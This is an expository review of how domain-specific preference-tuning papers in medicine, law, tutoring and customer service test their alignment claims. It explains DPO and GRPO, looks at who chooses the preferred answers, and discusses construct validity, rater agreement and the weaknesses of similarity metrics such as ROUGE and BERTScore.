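# How papers that align language models for medicine, law, education and customer service test their claims, and what a credible test would need

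## What these papers do and what they claim

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, so that the model produces answers like the better one. Developers first used it at scale to make general chatbots more helpful and less likely to cause harm, and researchers have since applied it to specific fields. They collect such pairs from medicine, law, education or customer service, train a general model on them, and report that the new model is better aligned with doctors, lawyers, teachers or customers.

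These papers rely on very different kinds of evidence. Some researchers measure how closely the model's answers resemble answers that professionals wrote. Others count correct exam answers, use a second language model to pick the better answer, or show outputs to a few specialists. The patients, clients, students or customers the answers are meant for may have no part in the test. The papers discussed below are a selection, so they can illustrate a practice but cannot show how common it is.

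### From base model to evaluation

Most of these projects start with a base model already trained on a very large body of text. The researchers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers from the field and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as training the model to mimic the gold-standard responses.

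The researchers next build preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The label source is the person, rule or other model that decides which answer is preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the SFT model writes two answers to every prompt and people mark the one they prefer. Papers on professional fields often use existing material instead, for instance by treating a professional's recorded answer as the preferred one. The researchers then train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a reinforcement learning method, and evaluate the result.

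*DongYuan* (2026), on treating digestive disorders with both Chinese and Western medicine, is a typical case. Its developers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 4,000 samples and then applied DPO, which they describe as bringing in the decision-making preferences of clinical experts. In law, *LegalDrill* (2026) uses SFT as a warm-up before DPO, while *JPO* (2026), on predicting criminal judgments, starts reinforcement learning from the SFT model. *PEARL* (2026) lists research on tutoring that uses plain fine-tuning, DPO and several reinforcement methods.

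*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on the same data, 8,201 treatment records from a hospital at Sichuan University. The base model already had medical training. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scan reports and history, the model had to produce a diagnosis, a type of assisted reproduction, a drug protocol and a starting dose, and explain its reasons. After SFT on 80% of the records, the researchers assembled 1,678 cases for the next stage, giving extra weight to rare and confusing ones. For DPO, they used the doctors' recorded decisions as the preferred answers and the SFT model's outputs as the rejected ones.

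### The DPO loss

Preference tuning used to need two stages after SFT. A separate reward model first learned to predict which answer people would prefer, and a reinforcement algorithm then trained the language model to score well on those predictions. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under a standard model of how preferences arise (the Bradley-Terry model), one can express the reward through the language model's own probabilities and train on the pairs directly. Training then minimizes this loss:

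$$\text{loss} = -\operatorname{mean}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)\big], \qquad h_w = \log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)}, \qquad h_l = \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") answer to a prompt and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after that prompt.
- $q(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model.
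- $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the two answers. A log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less so.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. It governs how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
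- $\operatorname{mean}$ is the average over all pairs.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one pair has a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected answer. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns 0.5 into about 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.47. The loss started at log 2, or about 0.69, because the two models were identical at the start of training and both log-ratios were zero.

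The loss measures only change from the reference model. In the worked pair, the balance between the two answers has moved by 5 log units towards the preferred one. If the reference model favored the rejected answer by 8 units, the tuned model still favors it by 3, and the loss is still 0.47. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this happens in practice, and that DPO rarely flipped a pair that the reference model had in the wrong order. They tested well-known open models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, and most gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. Length explains some of this, since preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. But on one dataset the models reached only 53 to 54% even after a correction for length.

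The main reinforcement alternative in these papers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs a reward for each answer instead of pairs. For every prompt the model generates a group of answers, and each receives a reward. Training then works with what *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the advantage of an answer, which compares its reward $r$ with the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards in its group:

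$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, again with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

With GRPO, the reward defines what counts as good. Liu and colleagues rewarded agreement with the doctors' records, with weights of 0.3 each for the type of assisted reproduction and the drug protocol, and 0.2 each for the type of infertility and the starting dose. A dose within 25 units of the doctor's received full credit. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) uses a reward that favors tutoring by questions. When asked why the sky is blue, the base model explains the scattering of light, while the tuned model responds with questions about what color the sky is at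 sunset and why that might be. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, describes a trade-off between rewards for each response, which are "learnable but gameable", and delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisier.

### Four claims in one word

Savage and colleagues noted that people describe DPO as giving better alignment with human preferences, and that the description is ambiguous. It leaves open whether the model reasons better, summarizes better or does anything else that clinicians care about. In papers on professional fields, "aligned" can cover at least four claims:

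- Fit: the model reproduces the choices in its preference data, including pairs held back from training.
- Expert approval: professionals in the field rate its answers above those of the earlier model.
- Recipient preference: patients, clients, students or customers would choose its answers.
- Recipient benefit: those people end up better off, with a correct decision, a resolved complaint or a higher test score.

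Authors often state one of these and measure another. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, want replies to hotel reviews that match customers' preferences or maximize their satisfaction, but the preferred answers in their training pairs are the replies hotel managers wrote. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, name clinician preference as their target and had physicians verify 7,034 preference examples, but their headline result is 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult health conversations. *Empathy by Design* (2025) says that aligning models with human preferences "fosters holistic improvement", and bases this partly on similarity to reference responses, the stored answers against which the researchers score outputs. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*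 (2026), the evidence for a "DPO-aligned" model is how often it declines to answer and how close it comes to reference answers.

A model can fit its preference data without producing output that experts approve of, as an invented case shows. Suppose a hospital tunes a model on pairs of discharge summaries in which the longer summary was nearly always the preferred one. The model picks the preferred summary in 95% of held-out pairs. But when ward doctors compare its summaries with the old model's, they choose the old model's, because the new summaries put the change of medication on the second page.

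In a legal example, housing lawyers rate the tuned model's advice letters above the earlier version's for accuracy and citations. Tenants facing eviction prefer the earlier version's letters, because in the new ones they must read through four statutes before learning whether they have to leave on Friday.

An airline's customers might prefer a tuned chatbot that apologizes warmly and promises a review of every complaint. But if the airline doesn't pay more refunds or pay them sooner, those customers are no better off.

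Education gives an example of the opposite. A tutor replies to questions with questions, and most pupils say they prefer the old tutor, which gave them the solution. At the end of term, the pupils with the questioning tutor score higher on a test they take without help. So a higher claim among the four can be true even when a lower one is false.

Real results also show that one measure can improve much more than another. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. The average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers grew 5.2-fold, from 0.10 to 0.54, while average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. Training greatly increased the model's confidence in distinctions it could already make but added few new ones. The researchers attribute this limit to how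 little knowledge a model of that size can store, so larger models may gain more.

In the infertility study, the GRPO model matched the doctors' recorded decisions best, with an average accuracy of 77.1% against 76.7% for the SFT model. When doctors compared answers to 100 cases without knowing the source, they chose the SFT model's answer 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the original doctor's plan 22.7%. Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. But the accuracy gain is under half a percentage point, so the finding is mainly that a small gain in accuracy did not predict which answers doctors would choose, rather than that accuracy and approval conflict. Neither measure shows what patients preferred or whether treatment worked.

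### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity to discuss the problem of claiming one thing and measuring another. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, empathy or the quality of legal advice. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide it into several parts. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important aspects of the construct. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it does not correlate with measures of something else. For example, a score for legal advice that rises and falls with the length of the answer has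 poor discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces convergent and discriminant validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) reports checking popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and finding significant gaps.

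Whether a measure is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The share of held-out pairs that a model ranks correctly is a reasonable measure of how well the model fits the data, but a poor measure of whether it benefits the people who receive its responses. A paper can therefore report this share accurately and still not support its main claim, if that claim is about benefit.

### Agreement between raters

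When people grade outputs, there is also the question of whether they grade consistently. The plainest answer is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but raters who both favor one label will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates $p_e$ by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products.

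Suppose two raters each call the tuned model's answer "better" on 80% of items and agree with each other on 80% of items. By chance they would both say "better" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say "not better" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Out of 100 items, both raters say "better" on 70, both say "not better" on 10, and they disagree on 20. Each rater says "not better" on 20 items, and the other agrees on only 10 of them.

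*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement, and 0.375 is well below that. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, cautions that such cut-offs are not universally accepted. Kappa can also be low when one label is much more common than the others, even if raters nearly always agree. For that reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage of agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures, which is sensible for human panels too.

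Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If the raters' grades differ by an average amount $D_o$, and chance alone would make them differ by $D_e$, then $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. Researchers can use alpha with more than two raters, with missing grades, and with ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the 100 items above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

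Rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items. Researchers often use it to compare a model's grades with human ones. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the raters disagree on the grade for every answer. A high value can therefore support a claim that some answers are better than others, but not that any of them is good enough to send to a patient.

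All of these figures measure reliability, or how consistent the raters are, and James stresses that reliability does not establish validity. Two lawyers who both reward long answers can agree closely even when clients can't use the advice.

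## Who decides which answer is better in the training data

DPO treats every label as correct. If someone swapped the preferred and rejected answers in all the pairs, the same loss would train the opposite behavior. So what a model is "aligned" with depends first on who or what chose the labels. The six papers below cover medicine, patents and tutoring, and their label sources range from hospital doctors to a scoring formula and GPT-4. None of the six describes a patient, an inventor or a student choosing the better answer.

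### Doctors and clinicians

The most direct way to collect expert labels is to have doctors judge the model's answers. Zhang and An (2024) did this in *MedGo* for a Chinese medical model built on the open model Qwen2-72B. Doctors marked each of the model's answers to questions physicians commonly face as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", which gave about 10,000 labels. Zhang and An do not say how many doctors took part or what made an answer acceptable, so an "unacceptable" label could mean a wrong dose, a missing warning or a brusque tone.

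The researchers also don't explain how they turned the labels into pairs, given that the doctors judged answers one at a time. If the model answered each question once, the researchers would have needed a second answer from another source. If it answered each question twice, they could form a pair only where the doctors accepted one answer and rejected the other, so 10,000 labels would give at most 5,000 pairs and probably far fewer.

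The paper's example of a pair has the prompt "Hello", the preferred answer "Hello, nice to meet you" and the rejected answer "Go away, leave me alone". Anyone could label that pair, and a model can't learn any medicine from it, but it is only there to show the data format, and the real pairs are presumably harder. The results also don't show what the doctors' labels added. MedGo answered 78.6% of the researchers' clinical multiple-choice questions correctly, against 65.3% for Qwen2-72B, but MedGo had also gone through further training on medical texts and supervised fine-tuning.

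In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between candidate outputs instead. MentalHospital is a simulated psychiatric service in which language models interview patients, diagnose them and plan their treatment. Another model plays the patients, using 1,193 real records with the identifying details removed. The researchers applied DPO to five small graders, each of which scores one aspect of the doctor model's work, such as empathy or diagnostic rigor, from 1 to 5.

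To train the graders, the researchers had 20 models play the doctor three times in each of 200 cases. Five large models then graded the work, each giving a score and its reasons. When enough of the five agreed on the score, the researchers used those assessments for supervised fine-tuning. Otherwise, a clinician read the case material and the five assessments and picked the one whose score and reasons best matched the quality of the work. These choices produced 3,823 preference pairs.

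This paper also doesn't report how many clinicians did the choosing. Its figure of 3,823 counts pairs of assessments, and one choice could produce several pairs. The researchers labeled every assessment with the same score as the clinician's pick as preferred, and all the others as rejected. Suppose the five scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the clinician picks one of the assessments that gave a 3. That makes two preferred and three rejected assessments, which can be combined into six pairs. In some of those pairs, the preferred assessment is one the clinician passed over, perhaps because its reasons were poor. A choice among five candidates allows four or six pairs, or none if all the scores match. If the researchers used every combination, the 3,823 pairs came from roughly 640 to 960 choices.

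This design makes good use of clinicians' time, since they see only the cases on which the models disagree. For the test, however, Yang and colleagues kept only samples to which three experts had independently given the same score. On those, the graders' agreement with the experts rose from 0.879 after SFT to 0.944 after DPO, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. The graders therefore match experts well where experts agree with each other, but the test leaves out contested cases, the kind that supplied the labels.

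### Rewrites preferred to the doctor's own answer

Doctors who answer questions online often reply briefly and without much warmth. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, wanted a model that comforts frightened patients as well as informing them. They took about 50,000 real exchanges from a medical advice site and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust. They also instructed it to rewrite the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the medical content. In every pair, they marked the soothing reply as preferred and the doctor's original as rejected.

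No person compared the two versions. The patients had no say in which reply was better, and GPT-4o mini had even rewritten their questions.

GPT-4o mini wrote every preferred answer and a human doctor wrote every rejected one, so the answers in each pair also differ in more than how comforting they are. The model can lower its loss by learning any consistent difference between them, such as length or a stock phrase. The paper prints two sample replies from the DPO model to patients with quite different problems, and both contain the sentence "I'm here to support you every step of the way".

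One patient fears he caught HIV when a condom broke, and has tested negative several times in the past three months. The DPO model reassures him, praises him for seeking help and says it will prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce his risk, but preventive treatment has to start within about three days of exposure. The other patient has burning pain in the feet. The SFT model suggests nerve damage as a cause and recommends a neurologist and an MRI scan, while the DPO model names no condition or test. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that the DPO model's emphasis on comfort can make its answers less informative.

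The labels were not the only problem. The model had only a billion parameters, and the SFT version told the first patient that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV". DPO also improved little on prompting. A second model that rates emotional content gave the DPO replies an average of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the untuned model and 0.64 for the untuned model when instructed to be comforting.

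### Written rules

Rules can replace human labelers if researchers can state in advance what a good answer looks like. For *RuleAlign*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote diagnostic rules for 32 urological diseases. Each rule sets an order of inquiry (symptoms, examination results, medical history, diagnosis) and lists the evidence that matters most for that disease. GPT-4 Turbo then turned existing medical questions into 2,267 training dialogues that follow the rules, and the doctor's turns served as the preferred answers.

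The researchers produced rejected answers in three ways. They sampled several replies from the SFT model and took the one that shared the least wording with the preferred reply, repeated a reply from earlier in the dialogue, or used a later reply too soon. Asking the same question twice is plainly a mistake for a doctor, but departing from the preferred reply may not be. If the preferred reply asks about fever and the model asks how long urination has been painful, the low overlap can make the model's question the rejected answer, even though a urologist might want to ask both.

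Whoever picks the rejected answers is also part of the label source, because that choice affects the results. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary SFT outputs as the rejected answers, DPO left two of the three models they tested further from the reference dialogues than SFT alone had. Most of that loss disappeared when they used the deliberately worse answers instead.

Urology specialists reviewed all the rules but did not choose between answers. They also checked 100 of the dialogues, and about 70 passed. If that rate held for the whole training set and the researchers kept every dialogue, about 680 of the 2,267 dialogues would contain preferred answers that a specialist would not approve. The paper describes no role for patients.

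Patent law seems better suited to rules. A patent contains numbered claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim refers to an earlier one and narrows it. Terms need a proper introduction, so a claim may refer to "the processor" only if "a processor" came first, and US examiners can reject claims that break this rule. Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026), in *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, trained a model to write claims from a description of the invention. For each of up to 2,000 descriptions it wrote two sets of claims, and a formula scored them out of 4.5 points:

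- up to 1.5 for having about as many claims as the granted patent
- up to 1.0 for drafting conventions, such as semicolons and references to earlier claims
- up to 1.0 for introducing terms properly
- up to 0.5 for having about the same length as the granted claims
- up to 0.5 for using the same words as the granted claims

The researchers then built 5,417 pairs. In some, the granted claims were preferred to one of the model's attempts, and in others the model's better attempt was preferred to its worse one. They also multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the score $s$ of the rejected claims:

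$$\text{weight} = 1 - \frac{s}{4.5}$$

A rejected set that scores 3.6 has a weight of 0.2, and one that scores 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, so the worse set counts four times as much in training. The weighting seems to help on this task. The model's outputs were complete and well-formed sets of claims 31.6% of the time with ordinary DPO and 84.2% with the weights. A control with equal weights but the same overall size of training step reached 71.4%, so most of the gain came from the step size. Yoo and colleagues caution that they ran each version only once.

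The researchers describe the weight as reflecting the "degree of statutory violation", but they cite a legal rule only for the point awarded for introducing terms. Another 2.5 points measure similarity to the granted patent. If the granted patent has 14 claims, a model that writes seven legally sound claims loses 0.75 points for the missing ones, while a model that writes 14 but fails to introduce half of its terms, which is a legal defect, loses only 0.5. No component directly checks whether dependent claims narrow the earlier ones, although the researchers call this a statutory requirement. When they scored granted claims against themselves, the average was 85.49 out of 100, partly because human drafters don't always introduce terms the way the formula requires.

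Two patent practitioners later rated outputs for 200 inventions, but they did not help produce the labels. Inventors influenced the labels at most indirectly, through the granted claims their attorneys had drafted for them.

### Pairs from a teaching scheme

In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) wanted a tutor that gives hints before solutions. They used conversations about biology in which GPT-4 wrote both the student's and the tutor's lines. With every reply, the tutor also had to give three codes from a fixed scheme: how good the student's answer was, what to do about it, and whether the current step of the problem was finished. For example, the scheme calls for feedback and a hint after a wrong answer, and allows the solution only after several failed attempts.

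A smaller SFT tutor then replied at the same points in the conversation. Wherever any of its three codes differed from GPT-4's, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as preferred and the smaller tutor's as rejected, assuming that GPT-4 was the better teacher. They set aside 600 conversations with 4,921 tutor turns for this, but turns with identical codes gave no pair, so there were fewer pairs than turns. The paper calls its methods "learning from human preferences", a common name for algorithms like DPO, but no teacher or student expressed a preference.

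This labeling method has two weaknesses. First, if GPT-4 marks a student's correct but unusual answer wrong and the smaller tutor marks it right, the smaller tutor's reply becomes the rejected one. Second, the codes describe the type of reply rather than its quality. A clear hint and a confusing hint can have the same three codes, in which case they never form a pair and the model learns nothing about the difference.

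The tuned models did come to favor hints, though most of the change came from SFT rather than DPO. Sonkar and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, direct solutions had a perplexity only 0.02 higher than hints before any tuning. The gap grew to 0.67 after SFT and 0.75 after DPO. Perplexity doesn't show whether real students learn more from such a tutor, and the researchers call for user studies.

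### Users as labelers

MedGo comes closest to having the recipients of its answers supply the labels. Zhang and An report that physicians at Shanghai East Hospital consult the model in their daily work and submit about 1,000 pieces of feedback a day, which the developers plan to use for further tuning. If the model's answers are meant for doctors, this feedback comes from the recipients, but the patients whose treatment may depend on those answers still have no say.

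In customer service, similarly, support operators accept or reject replies that a model suggests. This gives developers many cheap but noisy labels, which reflect the judgment of the person who sends the reply, not the customer who reads it. Other researchers have used no human judges, either by having GPT-4 use service theory to write pairs of replies to hotel reviews, or by having a model that plays the student score a tutor's answers. Developers can evidently publish claims about alignment without labels from patients, clients, students or customers.

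### The argument for expert labels

The people who receive a model's answers often can't detect errors in them. A patient who fears HIV might well find an offer of preventive drugs reassuring, while a doctor would see that it comes months too late. An inventor can tell whether a set of patent claims describes her machine, but she is unlikely to notice the drafting error when "the processor" appears before "a processor". If these users chose the preferred answers for the training data, they would sometimes choose pleasant and confident mistakes, and training would make those mistakes more common.

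Some errors also appear too late for the recipient to report them. A client may be satisfied with a badly drafted will for 30 years, and the flaw is discovered only after he dies. A lawyer can find the flaw on the day the model writes the will.

Experts may also know a lot about the people who receive the answers. A nurse who has explained insulin to hundreds of patients knows which instructions they get wrong, and her labels could reflect that, depending on what the researchers ask her. If they ask only whether an answer is acceptable, as in MedGo, she may check the dose without considering whether patients would misunderstand the instructions.

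### What experts cannot report

Even an experienced expert can't report what a particular recipient understood. A neurologist knows what "peripheral neuropathy" means, so she can only guess whether a patient would understand the phrase. The patient could show what he understood by explaining the advice back in his own words.

Under MentalHospital's scoring guide, replies get the lowest empathy score if they make the patient "more likely to feel 'answered' rather than 'understood'". A clinician has to infer how the patient felt from a transcript, and nobody could check the inference because a model played the patient. The tuned graders gave human experts an average of 1.22 out of 5 for empathy and the best language model 2.16. Perhaps the experts were brusque in a text interview, or perhaps the graders give too much credit for explicit phrases of sympathy. Ratings from real patients would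 help show which explanation is right.

Experts don't always know what each recipient wants. Two treatments for a bad knee may both be medically sound, and a roofer who can't afford three months off work may reasonably choose the one his surgeon ranks second. A lawyer may prefer the letter that wins the largest settlement, but the client may mainly want the dispute to end before she moves abroad. If only surgeons and lawyers label the training data, the model learns their priorities, or their guesses about other people's, and users may mistake these for medical or legal knowledge.

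Who should label a pair therefore depends on how the two answers differ. If one contains an error, an expert should decide, but if both are correct and differ in clarity, tone or the goal they serve, the recipient knows things the expert doesn't. Researchers could let experts remove wrong or unsafe answers and recipients choose among the rest. In Tsai and Chen's project, doctors could have discarded faulty rewrites, and patients could then have compared the remaining ones with the doctors' original replies. The patients might well have preferred the rewrites, as the researchers assumed, but the comparison would have tested that assumption.

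Collecting both kinds of label would cost more than collecting either alone. The patients who volunteer may differ from those who most need the answers, and the doctors who volunteer may not be typical either. When a patient or a doctor chooses between two texts, the choice doesn't show which one would have helped. These are good reasons to be careful about whom to ask and what to conclude with either kind of label.

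## Similarity to reference answers and accuracy on benchmarks

The easiest way to test a tuned model is to compare its answers with reference answers. A program can score thousands of outputs in minutes, without a doctor, lawyer or customer reading any of them. If every question has a few fixed options, the program counts how often the model picks the right one. For free text, it measures how similar each answer is to the reference. A high similarity score indicates a good answer only if the reference is good and the measure detects the differences that matter.

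### Counting shared words

The best-known measures of this kind are the ROUGE family, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for comparing automatic summaries with summaries that people had written. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Its precision $P$ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and its recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. Researchers usually combine the two:

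$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a man with crushing chest pain asks what to do, and the reference answer is "Go to hospital now". One model replies "Do not go to hospital now". This reply contains all four reference words, so its recall is 1, and four of its six words are in the reference, so its precision is about 0.67. Its F1 score is therefore 0.8. Another model replies "Call an ambulance immediately", which is sound advice but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

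Other versions of ROUGE also give the dangerous reply a high score. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words and gives it an F1 of 0.75. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, which gives 0.8 again. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines all three by recall alone, which gives the dangerous reply a perfect score of 1.

The example is extreme because the texts are so short. In a longer text, a sound answer nearly always shares some words with the reference, but a misplaced "not" changes the score even less. Adding one to an exact copy of a 200-word reference lowers ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.998.

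### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text. Texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, if we treat each list as a vector. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions of two vectors $a$ and $b$ are:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

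*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) applied this to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's embedding also depends on the words around it. For each token in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the output, and recall is the average of these similarities. If a reference has four tokens with best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, recall is 0.8. Precision is the same average calculated for the tokens in the output, each matched to its most similar token in the reference. The F1 formula combines the two as before.

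BERTScore handles paraphrase better than counts of shared words do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, an older overlap measure for translation, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign".

Raw BERTScores are easy to misread because even unrelated sentences score high. An example in the documentation of the software package *bert-score 0.3.13* has a raw F1 of 0.959. When the package rescales scores so that random pairs of sentences average 0, the same example scores 0.759. Random pairs must therefore have a raw average of about 0.83 with the model used in the example. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but it keeps readers from mistaking 0.83 for a good result.

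Researchers can also compare a single embedding of the whole answer with an embedding of the reference. Unrelated texts also score well above zero on this measure. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts their similarity at 0.4 to 0.7 for one common family of models. The range depends on the embedding model, so researchers need to report how unrelated answers score with the model they use.

*Empathy by Design* used DPO to tune three open models for people who care for relatives with dementia, and evaluated them partly by how similar their whole answers were to reference answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity rose from 0.793 to 0.834 with one embedding model and from 0.798 to 0.847 with another. The paper interprets such gains as closer adherence to the meaning of the references.

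That may explain part of the gain, but style could also explain it. The developers made the training pairs by asking a language model for a friendly, simple answer of about 100 tokens as the preferred one and a cold, technical answer of about 200 tokens as the rejected one. Language models also wrote the 500 test questions and their reference answers from published material on caregiving. If those references are short and friendly too, the tuned model could move closer to them without becoming more accurate. The developers themselves criticize an earlier caregiving system because its search component, which also compares embeddings, can miss negation and word order.

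The project's other measures also need careful interpretation. What the developers call "Modified BERT-Score" is actually a score given by a language model that reads both answers. Another language model scored empathy. The developers write that Llama's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but their results table shows 0.696 and 0.725. They also report that formality, their stand-in for politeness, increased across models, but Mistral's score fell from 0.964 to 0.856. No caregivers rated the answers, so the evidence for better alignment comes entirely from automatic scores.

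### How closely the scores follow expert judgment

The reputation of similarity scores comes from machine translation. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with human ratings of 149 translation systems, and for most language pairs even a system's average BLEU score had a correlation above 0.9 with its average human rating. But a doctor answering a worried patient has far more choice about what to include than a translator, whose source sentence largely determines what the output should say.

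Medical reports fall in between, and the evidence is mixed. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on cone-beam CT scans, BLEU and ROUGE-L had rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 in absolute value with radiologists' preferences and 0.53 to 0.56 with those of other clinicians. Reports with higher scores also tended to omit less. The researchers consider the scores useful for screening many reports but still want experts to check for safety.

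*RadEval* (2025) compares automatic scores with the number of significant errors that radiologists found. Across all reports, ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore had no statistically significant relationship with the error count. Among reports on the same scan, higher BLEU and BERTScore scores were associated with fewer errors. Such scores may therefore help to rank several drafts for one patient, even if a hospital can't use them to judge whether a particular draft is safe.

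The relationship is weak partly because a reference often contains things the model could not have known. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, studied physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions. They used a language model to split the summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes, the only material given to the models that wrote summaries. This search found support for just 18.8% of the facts, so a model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss more than four fifths of the reference. The rest may come from conversations with the patient, decisions on the day of discharge or the physician's own conclusions.

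ROUGE-L also correlated more strongly with agreement on facts that the notes did not support than with agreement on facts that they did. A model could raise its score by guessing the follow-up plan that the physician chose. The summaries by Llama 3.3 70B contained 3,574 facts that the notes supported but the physicians' summaries left out. Some of these may be useful to the next doctor, but the extra words lower ROUGE-L precision.

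Omissions can be dangerous as well. The survey *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) warns that a summary with a high ROUGE score may leave out critical negative findings. For example, a summary might repeat almost everything in the reference except that the scan showed no bleeding. Researchers still use these scores, but some now add other tests. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore but also uses a language model to check each claim in the output against the clinician's summary.

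In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) present ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a third similarity measure as results on "helpfulness". They tuned GLM4, a general model with 9 billion parameters, to answer questions about Chinese law. Its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.150 to 0.340, compared with 0.266 for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. But GPT-4o did better on the truthfulness of its legal claims, which a language model scored at 9.30 out of 10, against 9.08 for the tuned GLM4.

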